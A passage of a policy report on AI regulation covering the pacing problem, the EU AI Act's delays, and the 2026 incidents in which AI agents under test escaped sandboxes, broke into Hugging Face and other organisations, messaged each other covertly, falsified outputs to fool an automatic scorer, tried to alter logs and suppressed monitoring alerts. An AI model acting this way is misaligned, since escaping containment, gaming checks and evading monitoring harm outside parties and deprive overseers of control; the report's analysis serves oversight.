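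Existing regulation is weaker for a model that has no particular use, that the company has not released, or that could help cause a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. No sector regulator is responsible for such a model until someone applies it to a regulated task, and most general laws apply only after harm has occurred.

Relying on broad existing powers also leaves officials room to abuse them. This is the main fear of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which worries that officials could, for instance, punish a company for the opinions its chatbot expresses. Cato argues that the government used export controls against a leading AI company with little or no justification. It also argues that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their recent commitments, and that no thresholds define a failure. This vagueness makes the rules hard to assess,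 because nobody can count how often companies break a commitment until someone defines what counts as breaking it.

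## Can lawmaking keep pace with AI?

Legislators could repair some of these tools by giving regulators better access and clearer powers. But passing such laws often takes years, and AI systems change in the meantime. Technology's tendency to change faster than the law is called the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces a version of the evidence dilemma to this lag. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) adds a political cause, that governments have become worse at adapting. If so, faster drafting alone will not solve the problem.

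### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). He called this later difficulty entrenchment. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people know little at first because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only after people build it into products and use it widely.

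Generative AI fits this description fairly well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. A government that restricted chatbots in 2021 would have inconvenienced hardly anyone, but it could have said little about the harms it was preventing.

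Some parts of AI are more entrenched than others, though. Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology include large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and data centres have all three. The models that run there are easier to change, because developers replace them often. A rule about testing the next model can therefore take effect quickly, even if a rule about where to build data centres cannot.

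Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open, look for mistakes early and prefer choices with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the choice proves wrong. For AI law, this suggests that legislators should focus less on predicting the technology and more on making their rules easy to correct.

### How far AI moved during two legislative processes

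The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about 63 months later. One way to express that delay is by how much the length of tasks that AI can complete grew in the meantime. If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

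METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI systems can manage doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would double nine times in 63 months, going from one minute to about eight and a half hours. Bengio and colleagues report that the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete went from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, which implies a similar doubling time of seven and a half months or less.

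| Date | Step in the AI Act | Months since proposal | Growth in task length, at one doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | 0 | None |
| December 2022 | Council's position | 20 | 7-fold |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | 26 | 13-fold |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | 32 | 24-fold |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | 39 | 48-fold |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 | 156-fold |
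| August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers begin | 63 | 512-fold |

California was much quicker. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. By then AI was also improving faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. At one doubling every four months, task length grows 8-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate used for the AI Act.

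The comparison is somewhat too favorable to California. SB 53 followed the vetoed SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. Counted from that date, the process took nearly two years, and task length grew about 50-fold at the four-month doubling rate. SB 53 is also a far narrower law than the AI Act, and the EU needed agreement between its Parliament and 27 governments.

Task length is an imperfect measure of how far a law has fallen behind. METR's tests mostly use software tasks, and the result can depend heavily on the scoring, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that can answer expert-level science questions still struggle to count the objects in a picture. A 500-fold increase in task length also does not mean 500 times the danger. Some rules hardly go out of date at all. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense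 for a strong system as for a weak one, whereas a list of required tests goes out of date much faster.

### What the drafters added after 2021

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out that the Commission's proposal predated ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. This approach works poorly for a model that thousands of other companies will build into their own products.

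The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), it had added provisions to extend some requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left how they would apply to a later implementing act. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that the Council's definition of general-purpose AI included systems for functions such as speech recognition and translation, so it could have covered fairly narrow tools.

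Parliament's June 2023 position came closer to addressing the systems people were by then worried about. It defined general-purpose AI as systems that could be adapted to many applications they weren't specifically designed for, and it created separate duties for providers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead, but Agence Europe reports that Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed in the December 2023 negotiations. The final Act set duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that carry systemic risk.

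The slow passage of the EU's AI Act had an advantage, because it gave the drafters time to respond to ChatGPT. If the EU had finished the Act within 18 months of the proposal, the law would have contained hardly anything on general-purpose models, and the EU would have needed to amend it almost at once.

But the number of models above the threshold they chose soon grew. In July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU as exceeding 10^25 operations, although researchers estimated that GPT-4 and a few others did too, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). By early 2025 the number was around 20, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). In April 2026 Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. The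 AI Office will therefore soon have to supervise dozens of models in a category that had only a handful in 2024. This doesn't prove that the threshold is too low, because all of these models may deserve scrutiny.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 shows a different kind of lag, in which rules already passed take effect later than planned. This amendment moved the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028.

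The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Omnibus, explain the decision. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. The Commission had also missed its own 2 February deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. Legal 500 reports that the final guidelines were still unpublished on 20 November.

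In this case, lawmaking moved faster than the work of the institutions the law depended on. Faster legislation would have made the problem worse, because the duties would have started even longer before the standards were written. The European Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The legislators preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty, but the same problem could recur in December 2027 if the standards are late again.

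The EU can amend a law fairly quickly when it wants to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force about eight months later. During that time, legislators added the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, citing the spread of such systems since they adopted the Act. The ban was easier to agree on than the original Act because it concerned a specific harm that people could already see.

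### Rules that officials can revise

Adaptive regulation lets officials adjust rules as the technology and the evidence change, without new legislation each time. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that effective regulation will depend less on one exhaustive statute than on several instruments that work together, including reporting duties, evaluation standards and reviews tied to capability thresholds. The AI Act already uses some of these instruments.

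#### Delegated powers

Legislators can delegate to the executive the power to change specified details of a law. Article 51 of the AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. Parliament and the Council can object to a change, but they don't have to pass a new law for it to take effect. California has no equivalent power for its threshold. Its Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from 2027, but they will take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

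The European Commission's power to update the threshold has so far produced little. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

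Part of the difficulty is that larger training runs are a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 operations and review it periodically, which would let the AI Office concentrate on the largest models. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk, even if better algorithms had made it more capable than any model of 2024. The possibility of change also makes planning harder for developers, who have to decide on a training run long before they know which duties will apply to the resulting model.

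#### Codes of practice

Experts can write a code of practice faster than legislators can write a law. The EU published its code for general-purpose models in July 2025, less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, though about two months after the Act's deadline. Most of the largest developers signed it. Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that Meta did not, and that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code gained wide participation quickly, but the signatures don't show whether it reduces harm.

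Speed also left some of the text unclear. The code requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still addressing how to interpret that commitment and what companies should do first. The code also gives companies less certainty than they might expect, because following it helps them demonstrate compliance but, according to the Omnibus's recitals, does not create a legal presumption of conformity.

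Voluntary codes also give industry influence, because companies can decline to sign if the drafters ask for too much, and so the drafters have a reason to ask for less. The companies also know far more about frontier models than anyone else. Collingridge warned about relying on a narrow group of experts, and Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure. A code that depends heavily on developers' research could repeat that mistake even if everyone acted in good faith.

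#### Rules triggered by capability

A rule can also take effect when a model reaches a stated level of capability, whenever that happens. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the AI Act was designed for rapid change because it assesses models by their capabilities and potential impact. This is partly right, since the Act covers models built after legislators adopted it. But in practice its clearest trigger is training compute, which is an imperfect proxy for capability.

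Capability triggers have had some use in practice, mostly in companies' voluntary policies. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. So such triggers can change what a company does. It is unknown whether the safeguards prevented an attack. The method also depends on reliable tests, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

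Legislators could avoid thresholds by writing in broad, technology-neutral language. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the US Copyright Act of 1976, whose drafters tried to do this. Home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes they had not foreseen. Broad wording keeps a law applicable for longer, but it leaves courts to decide how the law applies to each new product, and companies may wait years for a ruling.

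#### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely. This addresses the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, because officials can learn about a product while it is still easy to change. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox and gives smaller companies priority access. The European Commission planned to open it from 2028, so it has no results yet.

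Sandboxes probably suit a small company with a new diagnostic tool better than a frontier developer. The tool has a definite use that officials can watch, while a frontier developer may already be using a general-purpose model for risky internal work before any supervised trial begins. Sandboxes also take up technical staff whom regulators need for enforcement, and officials who have spent months helping a company with its product may find that product harder to reject.

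#### Expiry dates

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, so they have to reconsider it. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expires as a whole. The closest thing in the AI Act is a limit on the Commission's delegated powers, which last for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Nobody can yet say whether this limit will prompt a serious review.

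The Omnibus illustrates some of the problems with a hard deadline. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original high-risk duties would have begun, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* warned that many companies would have to revisit their compliance plans. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, so those that had gambled on a delay were better off. An expiring law would create similar uncertainty, and another opportunity for lobbying, before every renewal. If Parliament and the Council failed to agree in time, developers of the most capable models would immediately be free of the law's duties, even if their models had become more dangerous since it was passed.

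## How did the rules perform in the AI security incidents of 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computers of outside organisations. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Neither company had told its agents to attack outsiders. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for providers of systemic-risk models were already in force, so these incidents were the first real test of both. The rules could have helped by ensuring that officials were warned before the damage or learned about it afterwards.

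### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion first and stopped the agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

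The agents came from an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's own systems. The next day, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection that day and published its first account on 21 July.

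By then they had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before the breach of Hugging Face. In May, agents began using an internal software service to leave messages for each other, which OpenAI had not intended. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity and also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions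 and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the breach began.

The company acknowledges in its report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no date for those contacts.

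### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' raw chain of thought. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

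The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting a false solution. More than 7 per cent of the records contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. Yet the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. One of the most severe cases the investigators found was a proposed code change with a misleading description.

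These findings are much more detailed than OpenAI's first announcement, and METR took no payment for the work. But the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of its response from the investigation. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the warning signs in May. They also did not check OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before it was published.

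Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had not addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. Those failures may matter more to a regulator than the agents' reasoning does. One management question is why staff allowed the June evaluation to continue, and the main public account of that decision comes from OpenAI itself.

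### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days only if it is a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent threat, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

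One category is unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or their alteration or theft, when this causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach caused no reported injuries, so it falls outside this category regardless of what the agents reached inside OpenAI.

Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The causes it covers include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The breach therefore involved conduct of a kind the law covers, but the harm was far below the threshold.

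SB 53 also covers loss of control of a frontier model, but again only when it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the escape would have been reportable in this category only if it had injured or killed at least one person.

The remaining category does not require any harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", provided the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, treats this as the only category that might apply.

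In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation strengthened the evidence of deception by finding that agents had falsified outputs and tried to alter logs, but they were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The law's wording allows California to argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI to reply that its agents rarely tried to deceive a person.

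People also disagree about the exemption for evaluations. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, not to elicit deception of its own staff. A clearer case for the exemption is an April test that KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message. But the model went further than the researcher had asked, and it is uncertain whether the exemption would cover the extra steps.

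Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and was far less serious than an attack that kills dozens of people. But the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after running their first command on its systems, and similar skill directed at a hospital or power grid could be very dangerous. However, if greater hacking ability alone met the condition, almost any substantial improvement in a model could meet it.

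The developer may also have to investigate for a long time before it can decide whether an incident meets all these conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires companies to know, before they report an incident, what the report is supposed to help officials find out.

### The state's answer on 10 August

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He testified 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence that agents had falsified records.

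Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Compliance is hard to measure because a company that files no incident reports may have had no reportable incidents or may have failed to report them. The state cannot easily tell which without access to the company's records.

A spokesperson for the office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair point, because legislators wrote a transparency law aimed at catastrophes, and the Hugging Face breach was not one. But officials can still lack information they want even when the law works as written.

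Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident, and Calvin argues that its compulsory audits could have prompted earlier work on preventing such failures. Neither claim can be tested now. Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna wanted federal regulation instead.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the state would have learned little from the required report. Arnold and Llerena say existing incident laws require not much more than a date and a brief summary. The California Legislature also exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so people outside government would probably have learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than from a mandatory report. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so a similar breach in 2027 might not have to be reported there either.

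### How much warning could a wider law have given?

The dates in OpenAI's report show which changes to SB 53 might have mattered. The table compares the law's current 15-day reporting deadline with the 48-hour deadline that California's advisers proposed in November. It treats the law as if it had covered agents that escaped their limits without hurting anyone, and it treats each listed discovery as the start of the reporting period.

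| What OpenAI's staff had found | Report due under a 15-day limit | Report due under a 48-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents reaching the internet without permission | 10 June | 28 May |
| 27 June: alert traced to the cyber evaluation | 12 July | 29 June |
| 5 July: administrator-level compromise of an internal service | 20 July | 7 July |
| 20 July: likely link to Hugging Face | 4 August | 22 July |

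The breach began on 11 July. A report on the May activity would have reached the state a month before then, even under the existing deadline, so the narrow definition was the greater obstacle. The deadline would also have mattered for the two later warnings, because a 15-day limit let the company wait until after the breach had started. Neither limit mattered on 20 July, because OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly the next day.

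An early report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's responders had more information than a state official would have received, and they let the June evaluation continue. California also had no power to order an immediate shutdown, so a report would have helped only if someone at the state office had recognised the danger and persuaded OpenAI to act.

Wider reporting has drawbacks. Reports of minor escapes could overwhelm a small office, and a company that must report everything it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring fast reports only for the most severe events and collecting others at regular intervals, with some anonymised and combined. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid a reporting duty by skipping the assessment that would trigger it.

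### The other incidents

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. These incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta then reported that its models had also hacked real systems before release.

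The accounts include few of the dates needed to judge how quickly companies acted. A dash in the table marks a missing date.

| Case | Date of event | Date of discovery | When authorities learned | Legal reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, OpenAI agents | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI found the likely link | European Commission before 21 July; others — | None under SB 53, according to the state; position under EU law disputed |
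| Three organisations, Anthropic models | From April | — | European Commission before the public announcement of 30 July | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local; position under EU law disputed |
| Outside organisations, Meta models | — | — | — | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local |
| Incident at Google DeepMind | — | — | — | Not established |
| German website, OpenAI agents | May | — | — (Reuters reported it in early September) | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local |
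| Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI models | 18 June | — | Australian government on 10 September | None apparent under SB 53, as no physical harm is known |

The Google entry is based on a speech by the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she named Google DeepMind among the developers that had lost control of agents. She also mentioned independent organisations that evaluate models, so the risk extends beyond the companies that build them.

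The longest known delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the June event after 84 days. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that month, IBTimes UK reports. The delay is hard to assess without knowing when OpenAI discovered the event. If OpenAI found it in June, the company waited nearly three months to tell the government. If OpenAI found it in early September while reviewing old records, the company disclosed it quickly but had monitored its agents poorly.

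SB 53's reporting deadline, like New York's, starts at discovery and so addresses only the first problem.

### The EU's first enforcement steps

The breach came about three weeks before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Commission then moved fairly quickly. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies sent binding requests for information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission had not named any recipients before.

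Virkkunen also called a meeting of the independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Punto Informatico reports that, following the panel's advice, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. Uuk reports that in November the Commission then asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that newer frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

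Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to those in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as he believed had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a containment failure could bring a developer under the Act. Under another theory, from Bloomberg's sources, the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal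 research. A company could challenge either theory in court.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use their full powers under the AI Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and asked for more capacity to check them. So far, the public evidence consists of questions and replies. It shows that the EU can demand an account of an incident, but not yet what the Commission can do if the account is incomplete.

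### Federal and state investigations in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories in an industry-wide probe. An FTC official confirmed the probe on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach therefore cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have given the investigators more to examine.

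States acted under their general powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reports. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The office says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says it used the model only internally and never intended to release it.

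California went furthest. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in November. He called the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). His complaint also refers to a later problem, which OpenAI reported in early October, that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). That may come closer to SB 53's deception category, because the agents were in use rather than under evaluation. California would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

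### Attempts to widen SB 53

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

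This would close part of the gap. It would probably cover the intrusion into Hugging Face, but might not cover an agent that escaped and did something harmless on the internet. KQED describes such a near miss, in which a different OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Near misses could give officials the early warning they lacked in May and June.

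The proposal also drew suspicion because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, said that new requirements could protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs. He also thought that more capable models might need such requirements, and he saw no contradiction between the two points. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but the gap in the law exists regardless.

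On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including reporting duties for "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical incidents to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help officials learn about incidents that a company had not reported.

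The state would also license independent auditors and might assign them to developers itself. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so the laboratories would keep working with them. State assignment would weaken that pressure. Auditors would also have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have decided alone which parts of the July events outsiders would examine.

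Officials could also order a model's immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Legislators can introduce bills to enact these proposals when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

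### Did disclosure and public pressure work without the rules?

The record supports two different readings, and the first is that the governance regimes missed the events. SB 53 required no report, the EU did not yet have its enforcement powers, and no regulator is known to have received a warning during the weeks when OpenAI's staff were seeing signs of trouble. When officials did act, they often relied on older laws or on information that companies had already published.

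On the other reading, people managed without a special reporting duty. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after it ended. OpenAI identified itself the day after it found its likely connection to the intrusion, and later let outside investigators read its agents' private reasoning. Other developers disclosed their own incidents within weeks. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards and paused some training. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 4 August and then send the state a short confidential report.

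The second reading describes the Hugging Face case fairly well, but that case had unusual advantages. Hugging Face is a technology company that was able to detect the attack and willing to announce it. OpenAI would have struggled to stay silent, because Hugging Face was already investigating and had found traces of OpenAI's systems. The cases of the German website and the Medicare portal are less encouraging. The public learned about the German case from Reuters about three months or more after the event, and it took 84 days for the Australian government to learn about the Medicare case.

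It's also hard to tell how much the law influenced voluntary disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents shortly before its power to fine them took effect. They may have wanted to cooperate with a future enforcer, but they might have told officials anyway. Public pressure also came after the intrusions, so it could at most make later ones less likely.

The first reading is stronger on early warning, because the warning signs stayed inside OpenAI until after the damage. Voluntary disclosure in July did more to inform the public afterwards than SB 53 would have done, but it depended on what companies noticed and chose to reveal.

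The known cases are a selective record for the same reason. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control in testing, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, though some of the undisclosed cases may have been minor. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log such events systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, missed them, or kept them to itself.

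## Do AI companies keep their own safety commitments?

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice leave developers to write many of their own safety rules, so the effect of both depends largely on what those rules require and whether the companies follow them. A company can keep a vague promise without doing anything useful, or break a strict one and still take more care than its rivals.

### How a safety framework works

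In a typical framework, a company names a severe risk and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose that risk. It tests its models for that ability and promises to add safeguards or to stop if a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential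 critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Outsiders can check a company's safety promise only if it is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each measure of risk with a measure of the safeguard. A company might promise that if a model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task twice as often, its filters must block 99.9 per cent of test requests for that help. If the filters block only 98 per cent, the company would pause until they reach 99.9 per cent.

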